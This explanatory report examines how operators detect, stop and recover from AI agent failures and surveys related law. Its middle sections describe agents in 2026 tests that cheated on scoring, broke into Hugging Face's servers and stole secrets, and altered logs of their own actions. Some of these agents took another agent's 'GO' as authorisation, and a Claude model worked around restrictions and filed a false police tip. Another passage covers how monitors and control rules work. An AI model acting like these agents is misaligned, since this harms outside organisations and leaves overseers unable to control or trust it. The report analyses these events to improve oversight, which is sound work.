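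An AI agent that finds one tool blocked may well try another, whereas a trading algorithm whose orders fail doesn't usually invent another way to trade. An operator who stops agents tool by tool may therefore have to keep blocking more tools. With both kinds of system, stopping them doesn't undo what they have already done. The European kill function covers only unexecuted orders, and Knight was still left with billions of dollars of unwanted positions after its system stopped.

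### What the NCSC advises and what companies sell

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim guidance on AI agents on 20 August 2026. According to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*, the guidance advises organisations to keep an emergency shutdown that can rapidly "pull the plug" on an agent that behaves unexpectedly. Gulf News reports the NCSC's view that ending the agent's own processes may not be enough, and that emergency controls may also need to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the infrastructure that runs their models.

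Most of the advice concerns what an operator must build beforehand. SC Media UK lists a distinct identity for each agent and limited, short-lived credentials. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC also recommends separating the place where agents run from the supporting infrastructure and from the service that runs the model. An operator can then cut one connection without bringing down everything else. According to DIGIT, the most robust option for particularly high-risk work is an isolated environment with no outside connection, where the tools and information have been downloaded in advance. A kill switch has far less to stop when an agent runs in such an environment.

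Companies have begun to sell some of these controls. On 3 November 2026 the American security company CrowdStrike announced an AI Kill Switch. When an authorised administrator triggers it, it stops the running agent, blocks it from launching again on a chosen machine or group of machines, and cuts its access to the customer's network. It also records each action in an audit trail.

CrowdStrike's software can stop an agent at a gateway, a checkpoint that the agent's traffic passes through, but not yet on the endpoint, the machine where the agent runs. Endpoint stopping is due "soon", and on 2 December DQ Channels' *CrowdStrike introduces AI Kill Switch* still described it as planned. Until it arrives, a program that the agent has started on that machine could presumably keep changing local files. The block on relaunching also covers only the machines the administrator selects, so an agent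 might start up on another one.

In its announcement, CrowdStrike gives no figure for how quickly the stop takes effect. A person has to trigger it, so the total delay also includes the time that person takes to decide. Rival products differ mainly in how selective they are. JetStream Security says its product disables single agents without disrupting other work. MuleSoft says its halt holds even if an agent tries to evade it. These are all vendors' descriptions of their own products, and a buyer would want to see them tested.

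No product stops agents that belong to somebody else. Reid and colleagues point out that an organisation has full reach over a system only if it governs every agent in it. The retailer can block a supplier's agents from its own order database, but they will keep working everywhere else.

### Undoing the damage

After the halt, the retailer still has to identify about 670 wrong refunds. The payment tool's log lists every refund since the mistaken note appeared, and someone has to check each one against the real policy. The retailer can then ask customers for the money back, but the lost goodwill may be worth more than the $27,000 at stake.

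Other damage can't be repaired because the action also destroyed what was needed to repair it. PocketOS lost its database and its backups in the same nine seconds. A Google coding agent clearing one project's cache deleted a user's entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts at recovery largely failed. Another agent, while testing what a booking system would let it do, removed a stranger from a waiting list. When asked to undo this, it reported that it couldn't restore the person's place.

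Wang and colleagues conclude that nobody can add an undo button afterwards. Whether an action is reversible depends on what the agent was allowed to do in the first place. *Setting up an AI agent correctly*, from the British accountancy body ICAEW, gives the simplest precaution, which is to keep backups on disconnected drives, where the agent can't reach them or use its credential to delete them.

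Restarting needs as much care as stopping. Gulf News advises businesses to check unfinished transactions, correct records and find out whether any scheduled work is still active before they switch agents back on. The retailer would also have to remove the mistaken note. It could then start ten agents and check their refunds before starting the other 990.

### Why not rely on prevention instead?

Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, argued in a post on 23 November 2026 that a kill switch is the wrong focus. He wrote that drivers don't rely mainly on the emergency brake for safety (Hindustan Times, *Amazon AWS CEO Matt Garman says better engineering, not a ‘kill switch’*). He wants companies to build systems that control outcomes whatever is running inside them, and says an agent should have no more permissions than the person operating it. In TechRadar's *'Get the foundation right'*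 (2026), he compares a model to water that will find any crack in a foundation.

Stop latency calculations support much of this argument. A payment tool that rejects refunds above $500 has no latency, and only a limit of that kind would have saved PocketOS. But Garman also has a commercial interest, since Amazon launched several products for setting limits on agents a week after his post.

Shutting down a model can also do harm. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that workflows built on a model could break overnight if the model became unavailable, and that a switch without clear standards for its use could cause economic damage. Stopping a model everywhere may not be feasible. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch, and why is it hard to build* (2026) points out that large AI systems run across many data centres, with backup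 systems designed to keep the work going through an outage.

These are good reasons not to rely on shutdown, but operators still need it. Garman's comparison keeps the emergency brake as a last resort, and his argument about cracks also supports having a shutdown. If a model finds any gap in its limits, the operator needs a way to stop it when it gets through one that nobody knew about. The objection about data centres applies to stopping a model worldwide, which the retailer never has to do. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, says in the Arizona Daily Star article that a stop within one building or data centre could be "trivially easy".

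Barlet's objection is harder to answer, because an operator that fears the disruption from a shutdown will hesitate to order one, which adds to stop latency. The retailer can limit the disruption by keeping a manual process for urgent refunds and having milder stops available. ITPro also quotes Darren Guccione of Keeper Security, who says a kill switch wouldn't make AI secure by itself but would set an emergency baseline for developers to meet.

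### Stand-down drills

An operator can't know that a kill switch works until somebody has used it. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a stand-down drill, which checks that an agent told to stop can no longer access systems and has stopped acting. It argues that organisations should not give an agent access until it has passed, and that the drill must include agents working as a team, because testing agents one at a time can miss what they do together.

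The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, suggests questions that would make such a drill more realistic. It asks how long it would take to replace every credential, for both people and software, and when the organisation last actually did so. It also asks whether anyone would get an alert within an hour if something went wrong on a Saturday.

The retailer could run its drill on a copy of its systems with invented customers. It would start 1,000 agents, leave some refunds in the payment queue, crash the orchestrator and then press the switch. Staff should take the time of the last action from the logs of the payment tool and the customer database, because a dashboard may show only that the agents have stopped reporting. They would then leave everything halted overnight to see whether a scheduled job restarts the agents.

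If someone presses the switch at an agreed time, though, the drill measures only propagation, which is often the shortest part of stop latency. To time detection and decision as well, the retailer would have to plant a mistake in the copied policy file without telling the people on shift.

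## How long did people take to notice and stop agents in the 2026 incidents?

OpenAI staff saw warning signs in late May 2026 but didn't begin stopping the tests involved until 19 July, almost eight weeks later. By then, agents in those tests had broken into another company's systems. Anthropic took more than ten weeks to discover that one of its models had sent the police a false tip about a murder. The agents' speed explains little of either delay, because OpenAI staff saw parts of the problem several times but misjudged them or didn't pass them on, and nobody at Anthropic noticed the tip when it was sent.

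### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks in which an agent tries to exploit a software flaw. Each agent was meant to work alone and without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation research organisation METR, found that about 1,200 of the agents communicated through an improvised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the attackers were looking for information about how OpenAI scored the test, so that they could cheat.

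OpenAI's technical report on the incident says the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. It also gives most of the dates below.

| Date (2026) | What people at OpenAI knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage were unaware of the message board |
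| 27 June | A security alert led responders to ExploitGym agents using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of a shared service | They took the service offline, revoked the agents' access and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | They had fixed the flaws they knew about | They restarted the cybersecurity tests |
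| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security alert arrived at 12:03 UTC | Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | They contacted Hugging Face, and the two companies linked their investigations |
| 29 July | Staff found one more copy of a model from the same family | They shut it down |

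OpenAI hired outside advisers, including CrowdStrike, to check key findings. But METR's independent investigation covered only the agents' behaviour, so the account of how OpenAI's staff responded comes largely from the company.

### Four ways the response failed

OpenAI had software that checked models' reasoning for signs of trouble, but didn't run it on these tests. The agents regained internet access early on 8 July, soon after the restart, and OpenAI reports no alert about them until 19 July. That alert concerned their activity inside OpenAI's own systems, not the separate attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already found the intruders and locked them out on 13 July.

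A person could have stepped in during the attack if anyone had been watching. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* cites Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, or one every 12 seconds on average across hundreds of agents. This is far slower than the 1,000 actions a second in the earlier stop latency example, although the count includes only actions that Hugging Face recorded.

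On 27 June, responders had correctly traced the activity to ExploitGym and the message board, yet the advice was to let the test continue. OpenAI doesn't explain why. Other break-ins may have looked normal during a test where agents were supposed to break into software. On 5 July, responders recognised a serious compromise but treated it mainly as a set of security flaws to fix. They fixed those flaws, and the agents soon found others.

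Teams also failed to share information. The team that saw the message board in May and the responders who found it in June each had part of the explanation for the July outage. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling that outage didn't know the board existed or why the agents' messages mattered. The company says such behaviour doesn't always fit its usual categories of safety and security incidents, so it may need to involve several specialist teams.

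There is less evidence that anyone lacked the authority to stop the agents. OpenAI doesn't describe anyone trying to stop a test and being overruled. But it has since promised to clarify who can pause activity and who can approve a restart, which suggests this was unclear. Its report doesn't name the person who approved the restart on 7 July, two days after responders found that agents had taken control of a shared service.

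On 19 July, five hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first steps to stop the tests. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and created an administrator account. The alert came at 5:03 a.m. on a Sunday in California, where OpenAI is based. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July also came on weekends, though OpenAI doesn't say whether that affected the response.

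Halting everything took even longer. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the main model's family, then found another copy six days later. Staff may have missed the copy because it had received little traffic.

### Why no agent alerted a person

METR searched about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning for attempts to alert a person. It found three to six agents that considered alerting someone, and none that did. One reasoned that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task. Another wrote "We can notify? No user" and didn't try to find anyone.

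A few agents refused to take part in what the others were doing, according to OpenAI, and at least one took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. The agents also developed rules for asking one another to hold an action or for vetoing it. When one agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another vetoed this as social engineering, and the first obeyed.

These rules resembled an escalation system, but agents referred decisions to other agents instead of people. In one case, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. In another case, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object before going ahead.

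METR did most of the search with AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found mistakes in the agents' work and couldn't rule out deliberate deception, so the count of three to six is rough. The finding that no agent alerted anyone is probably more reliable, because a message to staff would have left traces outside these records.

A simple way to contact staff might have helped, since a single report from any of the 1,200 agents could have been enough. But most agents never considered contacting staff, so OpenAI would also have had to train or instruct them to report problems. The company is now training agents to ask for clarification or stop when a task is broken. There were 198 ExploitGym tasks that none of OpenAI's models had solved before the incident. They made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

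### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI announced several changes to how it watches and stops its agents:

- Monitoring software must check the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in training or tests.
- The most severe alerts automatically page staff at any hour, and those staff can end the experiment.
- Under the 30-minute rule mentioned earlier, those staff should pause the activity unless they can show that the alert is false.
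- Clearer rules will set out which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.
- OpenAI is building software to end a test if paged staff don't respond, and its eventual aim is fully automatic shutdown for severe problems.

The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that one new monitoring system checks every token and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. The system adds about 20% to the computing power required.

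OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks, which Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes as the company's first pause in development over safety concerns. But OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards weren't a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident alone. It had also found that a separate model, Astra, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk under OpenAI's own rules.

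On 27 June, staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new 30-minute rule, they would have had to pause it after a severe alert unless they could show that the alert was false. The activity was real, so if OpenAI had classed the 27 June alert as severe, the rule would have required a pause two weeks before the attack.

The rule could also have limited the damage on 19 July. If the system had taken 30 minutes to page someone after the 12:03 alert, and that person had used the full 30 minutes to investigate, the pause would have come at 13:03. That is 100 minutes before the theft of the 956 secrets, which OpenAI's timeline places at 14:43. This assumes that the alert would have counted as severe and that somebody would have answered it before dawn on a Sunday. Until the automatic version is ready, the rule depends on people following it.

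### Would the new monitoring have caught the attack?

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of model reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. The agents first extracted data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, so the 30-minute rule would have required a pause by 05:08 on 10 July.

Monitoring would probably have found something, because the agents often stated their plans plainly. METR found that they worked hard to alter the records of their actions but showed little interest in disguising their reasoning. Hundreds of agents were also discussing the same schemes, so OpenAI had many signs to find.

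But OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what had happened. For its investigation, it improved its monitors specifically to find the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. It doesn't say how many of those improvements are in the system used for the estimate, or how well the monitors it had in early July would have done. A fairer test would use incidents that the monitor's developers had never seen.

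OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate. If a test has 20,000 agents and the monitor wrongly raises a severe alert for one in 1,000, staff will receive 20 false alerts. False alarms seem especially likely in a test like ExploitGym, where the agents' task is to attack software. After dismissing many false alerts, staff may dismiss a real one too quickly.

The estimate also covers only when staff would have been paged, not what they would have done next. An earlier page helps only if staff then pause the test, and on 27 June they received an alert, identified the message board and let the test continue.

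### Anthropic's false police tip

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic began reviewing records of its own cybersecurity tests on 23 July and stopped all such tests that day. The review found three similar incidents, the earliest in April, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The incidents had gone unnoticed for up to three months, but Anthropic acted within a day of finding the first signs.

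Anthropic's next report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, described Claude taking unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, reports that most of the cases involved what Anthropic calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. In one, Claude submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before that step. Anthropic also announced in the October report that it had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

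The false tip came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had set to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it opened a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form, claiming to remember seeing someone near the scene who matched the description. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but didn't rule out submitting forms.

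The police website marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police department called the delay "unacceptable". According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026), Anthropic told the police that it had ended the testing process and added a validation step for future tests.

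Anthropic said that the incidents in its October report had minimal real-world impact. For the police tip, that was partly luck, since Anthropic had no control over the spam filter that stopped it. If the tip had reached a detective, the department might have followed a false lead for ten weeks before Anthropic discovered the mistake.

Anthropic had already strengthened its monitoring by then, mostly to catch agents that try to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gain internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for this behavior, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This is close to the automatic shutdown that OpenAI is aiming for. The classifier probably wouldn't have stopped the model that sent the tip, because that model was supposed to be on the internet and filling in a public form isn't an escape.

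### Which tools would have shortened each delay?

| Delay | Length | What would probably have helped | What wouldn't have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the late-May sighting to the first steps to stop the tests | About 54 days | Sending every report of unauthorised communication to one responsible team | A faster kill switch |
| From the 27 June alert to the first steps to stop the tests | 22 days | The 30-minute rule | More detection, since staff had already found the board |
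| From the 7 July restart to the next alert | 12 days | Monitoring the agents' reasoning | Clearer authority to stop, since nobody knew there was a reason to |
| From the 19 July alert to the first steps to stop the tests | 5 hours 34 minutes | An automatic pause | A better way for agents to report problems |
| From those first steps to shutting down the last known copy | 10 days | A complete list of running copies | A faster decision |
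| From the police tip to its discovery | 72 days | Regular checks of what agents submit to websites | A detector for escapes |
| From its discovery to telling the police | 9 days | A deadline for notifying people affected | Any limit on the agents |

The first three delays at OpenAI overlap, so the lengths shouldn't be added together.

Having a person approve each action would not have worked with tens of thousands of agents, but an automated reviewer had a better chance. OpenAI later tested its Auto-review system on records from the incident and found, in preliminary results, that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. OpenAI had left such safeguards off to measure the models' full hacking ability. A reviewer that allowed attacks on the assigned target but blocked everything outside the test might have let OpenAI measure that ability while still containing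 the agents.

Shorter runs would also have helped, by giving agents less time to find the message board and organise an attack. OpenAI found that agents became more likely to join the board the longer they worked on a task, and METR reports that some ran for days. But shorter runs would have made the test less useful, because OpenAI wanted to know what the models could do with a great deal of time. A less disruptive measure would have been to end runs on tasks that no model had solved, or at least to have a person check those tasks first.

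Events on 12 July give some idea of what a kill switch could have done. At about 01:30 UTC many of the agents stopped at once, including all 11 that METR identified as the main coordinators of the attack. METR doesn't know why, but suspects an outside process ended them. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, though the remaining agents continued until Hugging Face locked them out.

A halt ordered two days earlier might have prevented the breach, but it wouldn't have removed the material the agents left behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material from the earlier attacks and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI would have had to clear the message board and the agents' stored files before restarting any tests.

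The simplest protection against the police tip would have been a browser tool that could read pages but not submit forms, except on test websites that Anthropic controlled. This would have made some example tasks impossible on real sites, but it would have blocked the tip even if nobody had foreseen that Claude might contact the police.

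## Who may stop the agents, and what does the law require?

Anyone supervising agents should be able to pause them without asking permission, but restarting them after a real fault should take two people. When agents work across several companies, each company can stop only part of what they do. The law requires little so far. The European Union will require a stop function only for high-risk systems, starting in December 2027 at the earliest. As of early December 2026, the US Congress had several kill-switch bills before it but hadn't passed any.

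### Who can press stop

In October 2026 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised. He said an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task, The Next Web reported. A month earlier, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models. According to THE Journal, the draft ranks human control above finishing a task and requires models to accept shutdown, but Microsoft hadn't yet used it in training.

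A company still has to decide who the authorised person is. If only the retailer's support manager can stop refunds, a staff member who spots the mistaken policy note has to find her first. The note costs $2,667 a minute, so a four-minute search costs about $10,700, while a needless three-minute pause costs about $100. Each of the three people on shift should therefore be able to pause refunds without anyone else's approval.

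Halting all 1,000 agents for an afternoon costs more, about $20,000 in the earlier example, so the retailer might reasonably require two people to agree. This protects it against one employee who panics or wants to cause trouble. But the rule is safe only if one person can pause refunds first, so that the losses stop while the two talk.

The retailer could write the rules down like this:

| Step | Who can order it | Second approval |
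|---|---|---|
| Pause refunds | Any staff member, or monitoring software | None |
| Lift a pause after a false alarm | Any staff member, with a written reason | None |
| Halt all 1,000 agents | Support manager or her deputy | One other person, with refunds paused meanwhile |
| Restart after a confirmed fault | Support manager or her deputy | Someone who has checked the repair |

Someone whose work is falling behind shouldn't check the repair, because they have a reason to find that everything is fine. Agents can ask for a pause but shouldn't be able to approve a restart. In the July incident at OpenAI, one agent treated another's "GO" as permission to continue.

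Somebody also has to be awake to stop the agents. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes more than four people working 40 hours each, and a backup doubles that. A small company may not be able to afford this, but it could let software pause the agents at night and leave them paused until morning, or, while nobody is on duty, run only agents that can't do anything irreversible.

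### When someone stops useful work by mistake

A sensible rule for pausing agents will produce many mistaken pauses. In the earlier calculation, pausing refunds was worthwhile even if only about one alarm in 80 was real. At that rate, an employee who followed the rule perfectly would be wrong about 79 times out of 80. If her manager complains each time, she will start waiting for more evidence, and her delay in responding to the one real alarm will cost far more than all the pauses.

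Toyota's factories make stopping the production line routine. A worker who sees a problem pulls a cord to call a team leader. If the two can't fix the problem before the car reaches the end of the worker's station, the line stops. Pulling the cord is part of the job, so workers don't have to decide whether a problem is serious enough to risk annoying a manager.

The retailer could do something similar by promising in writing not to discipline anyone for stopping the agents in good faith. It should also keep the cost of a pause out of the shift's performance figures. When managers review a stop, they should ask whether the evidence justified it at the time, even if the alarm turned out to be false. If false alarms are too frequent, the retailer can change the trigger.

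### Where one operator's reach ends

Suppose the retailer rents its model from one company and its computers from another, and its agents also place orders with a supplier. All four companies can stop something:

| Company | What it can stop | What it can't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The retailer's access to the model | Programs the agents have already started |
| Cloud host | The machines that run the agents | Requests that other companies have already accepted |
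| Retailer | Its own agents, logins and payments | The supplier's agents |
| Supplier | The retailer's access to the supplier's systems | The same agents working anywhere else |

The supplier may be the first to notice a problem but have the least power to end it. Hugging Face was in this position in July, when it could lock OpenAI's agents out of its servers but couldn't shut the agents down.

Two of these companies may also disagree. IT Brew asks whether the vendor or the customer's head of IT should shut off AI that is built into business software. The retailer should settle this in its contracts, including whom the provider must call before cutting the retailer off and whom the retailer can call at night. Jason Rebholz of the security company Evoke Security advises IT teams to control their own agents and keep outside agents away from their systems, which is roughly what each company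 in the table can do.

Reid and colleagues divide collectives into three tiers, according to the rules that all the interacting agents share.

Under **singular governance**, one organisation governs every agent and can impose any control it likes. The retailer's 1,000 refund agents belong in this tier, even though another company runs the model. Reid and colleagues treat the retailer and its vendor as jointly deploying one agent, because the tier depends on who has authority over the system, not on who carries out each control.

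In **federated governance**, several organisations deploy agents in a shared environment under agreed rules. An online marketplace might let agents from 40 sellers negotiate with the retailer's agents. The marketplace could suspend any of them from trading there, but each agent would still be running on its owner's machines. A seller might also have good reason to keep its agent going when the retailer wants everyone to stop, because the seller gets the sale.

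In open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure that nobody governs as a whole. Any common rules are voluntary, and agents should not trust each other by default. A retailer can refuse to deal with an unfamiliar agent, but it may not know whose agent it is or whom to ask to stop it.

A company's tier depends on where it deploys its agents, and it can change without the company noticing. Reid and colleagues warn that a customer-service system built for humans can acquire outside agents when customers start using their own. A retailer with 1,000 agents might believe it governs the whole system while a customer's shopping agent is negotiating with one of its refund agents. Halting all 1,000 would end that conversation, but the customer's agent could keep making claims to the bank that issued the card.

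### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act is the main law in force that requires a way to stop AI. Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to intervene, or to "interrupt the system through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. For example, an agent shouldn't stop halfway through moving customer records. The people overseeing the system must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output.

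Article 26 requires companies that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. A company that gave the job to a junior employee who wasn't allowed to stop anything would break this rule. With some exceptions, the Act also requires two people to separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as face recognition, before anyone acts on it. This two-person rule doesn't apply to stopping a system.

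Many agents aren't subject to these duties. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products or is meant for one of eight listed areas, such as education, employment or the administration of justice. An agent that ranks job applicants would therefore normally be covered, but the retailer's refund agents probably wouldn't be.

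Lawmakers have also postponed the high-risk duties, which now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed areas and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no maximum time for a stop. The Act requires developers to test high-risk systems, but Article 14 doesn't require a drill of the stop button while 1,000 agents are working. A company whose stop function takes half an hour to reach every agent could argue that it complies, although a regulator might not consider this effective oversight.

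Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's approach to oversight poorly suited to systems designed to work largely without people. The approach is based on three assumptions: a system has clear boundaries when a company deploys it, its risks stay fairly stable, and each company's role is clear. All three can be false for a collective. If an orchestrator starts new agents during the day and some of them work with a supplier's agents, it is hard to tell which agents belong to the "system" that the stop button has to halt.

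### The bills before the US Congress

The American bills mostly concern the companies that develop the largest models, so they would reach an operator like the retailer only indirectly.

| Bill | Status in early December 2026 | Who would have to do what |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee | Large AI companies must be able to shut down their models and cut off users |
| AI Emergency Button Act | One senator blocked fast passage on 16 September; a House bill of the same name followed on 24 September | In the Senate version, companies selling advanced models must build in a kill switch |
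| Stop Rogue AI Act | Introduced in the House on 15 September | A federal standards agency must write standards for controlling agents |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House | Developers must obey emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model |

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) has the most detailed rules on stopping AI systems. It would apply to companies that offer others a system trained with more than $100 million worth of computing power and that earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop the model from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down.

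If a serious incident occurs, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to use any of these powers. The order would have to be proportionate, so the Secretary could begin by having the company suspend a few accounts. The company would carry out the order itself. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* points out that the government would have no shutdown button of its own. Officials could check afterwards, through audits and inspections, that the company had complied.

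Under the bill, a company that receives an order must act "as soon as practicable", but there is no maximum time for a stop. The bill doesn't require drills, and the department's published standards for shutting systems down would be voluntary. Fines would be up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency rules. For the smallest company covered, $20 million is 4% of a year's revenue from the system.

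An emergency order would probably come too late to stop a fast group of agents. The secretary must first determine that an incident has occurred, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and companies would have 15 days to report one. Such an order is better suited to a danger that lasts for days, or to a company that refuses to act.

Restarting gets much less attention. The bill doesn't set out what a company must prove before switching the system back on, or who approves the restart. A company can ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and go to court within 60 days, but the system stays off in the meantime unless a court intervenes.

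The bill might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that an incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The attack began during a test and used an unreleased OpenAI model, so OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the exemption applied. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so the outcome is uncertain.

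The FRONTIER Act would close part of this gap. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's development or internal use of a model, as well as its public release. The secretary would first have to find "an imminent catastrophic risk". That is a strict test, and the messages OpenAI's agents exchanged on an unauthorised board in June might not have met it.

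The Senate's AI Emergency Button Act would let the company decide whether to press the button. Its sponsor, the Republican John Kennedy, tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected that a broad requirement could reach search engines and medical software. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Kennedy rejected Paul's proposal that a committee study the subject first, because it could cause more delay.

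The Stop Rogue AI Act is the most relevant of these bills to the retailer. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write standards with several layers of security for organisations that use agents. Those standards could include a maximum time for stopping agents and regular drills.

Ted Lieu, the Democrat who sponsors the AI Kill Switch Act, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, because any bill that hasn't passed by then has to start again. Democrats won both chambers in November, and in January Lieu joins the leadership that sets the House's agenda. But AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that lawmakers still had no clear consensus on which ideas should become law. President Trump has resisted measures that might slow the industry and encourages companies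 to police themselves.

### A voluntary division of duties

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) drew up with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, has no legal force but is more specific than these laws about who should do what. Its principle on human oversight states that people can't approve every action in a long chain and should instead make decisions at set points, chosen according to how risky, sensitive and reversible each action is. Operators can relax these requirements as an agent proves reliable.

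A companion principle, interruptibility, requires that people can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent can't tamper with the means of doing so. The two principles divide the work:

- Developers build the stop function outside the agent's own reasoning, and give agents a way to pause and ask for a person.
- Companies that deploy agents decide when to intervene and which decisions need a person.
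- Whoever controls the place where an agent runs must reverse its effects when necessary, as well as halting it.
- Where agents cross company boundaries, whoever runs the orchestration software keeps oversight consistent along the whole chain.

The third duty goes beyond the AI Kill Switch Act, which does not require anyone to repair what a system did before it stopped. The fourth works in a marketplace with one operator but is harder to apply in an open environment, where there may be no orchestrator to hold the duty. Bengio and colleagues describe multi-agent governance as a pressing challenge and leave the safe retirement of agents to future work.

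### Does naming an overseer give that person power or only blame?

A company could meet a duty to name a human overseer by giving somebody a new job title. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest person can take the blame even if they had little power to prevent the failure. In her analogy, that person protects the system and the company behind it, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

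A 2018 crash in Arizona is a good test of her argument. A self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a woman crossing the road, and investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber's safety culture. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while Uber's own software was driving. Prosecutors decided that Uber wasn't criminally liable, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver could have braked, but her job was to watch for rare failures for hours at a time, which people do badly.

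The retailer could easily create a similar job. If it assigns one person on shift to oversee 1,000 agents, she can check about 1% of the cases they close. If the system were high-risk, Article 26 would entitle her to authority and support, but it doesn't limit how many agents she oversees. Article 14 requires the system to help her stay aware that people rely too much on automated output, but that awareness won't give her time to check more of it.

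There is also a serious case for holding people responsible for an agent's mistakes, since a company can't fire an agent or usefully sue it. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, cite a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. They point out that courts in negligence cases weigh the burden of a precaution against the seriousness of the harm it could prevent. On their reading, a responsible director couldn't approve an agent without some way to limit and revoke its authority. Directors also have a good reason to pay for a kill switch if they might have to explain in court why there wasn't one.

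California is testing how far existing law goes with a lawsuit it filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The court hasn't ruled on the allegation. Blycha and colleagues warn that if courts held companies liable for everything their agents do, regardless of fault, companies that couldn't trace or insure the risk might stop using agents.

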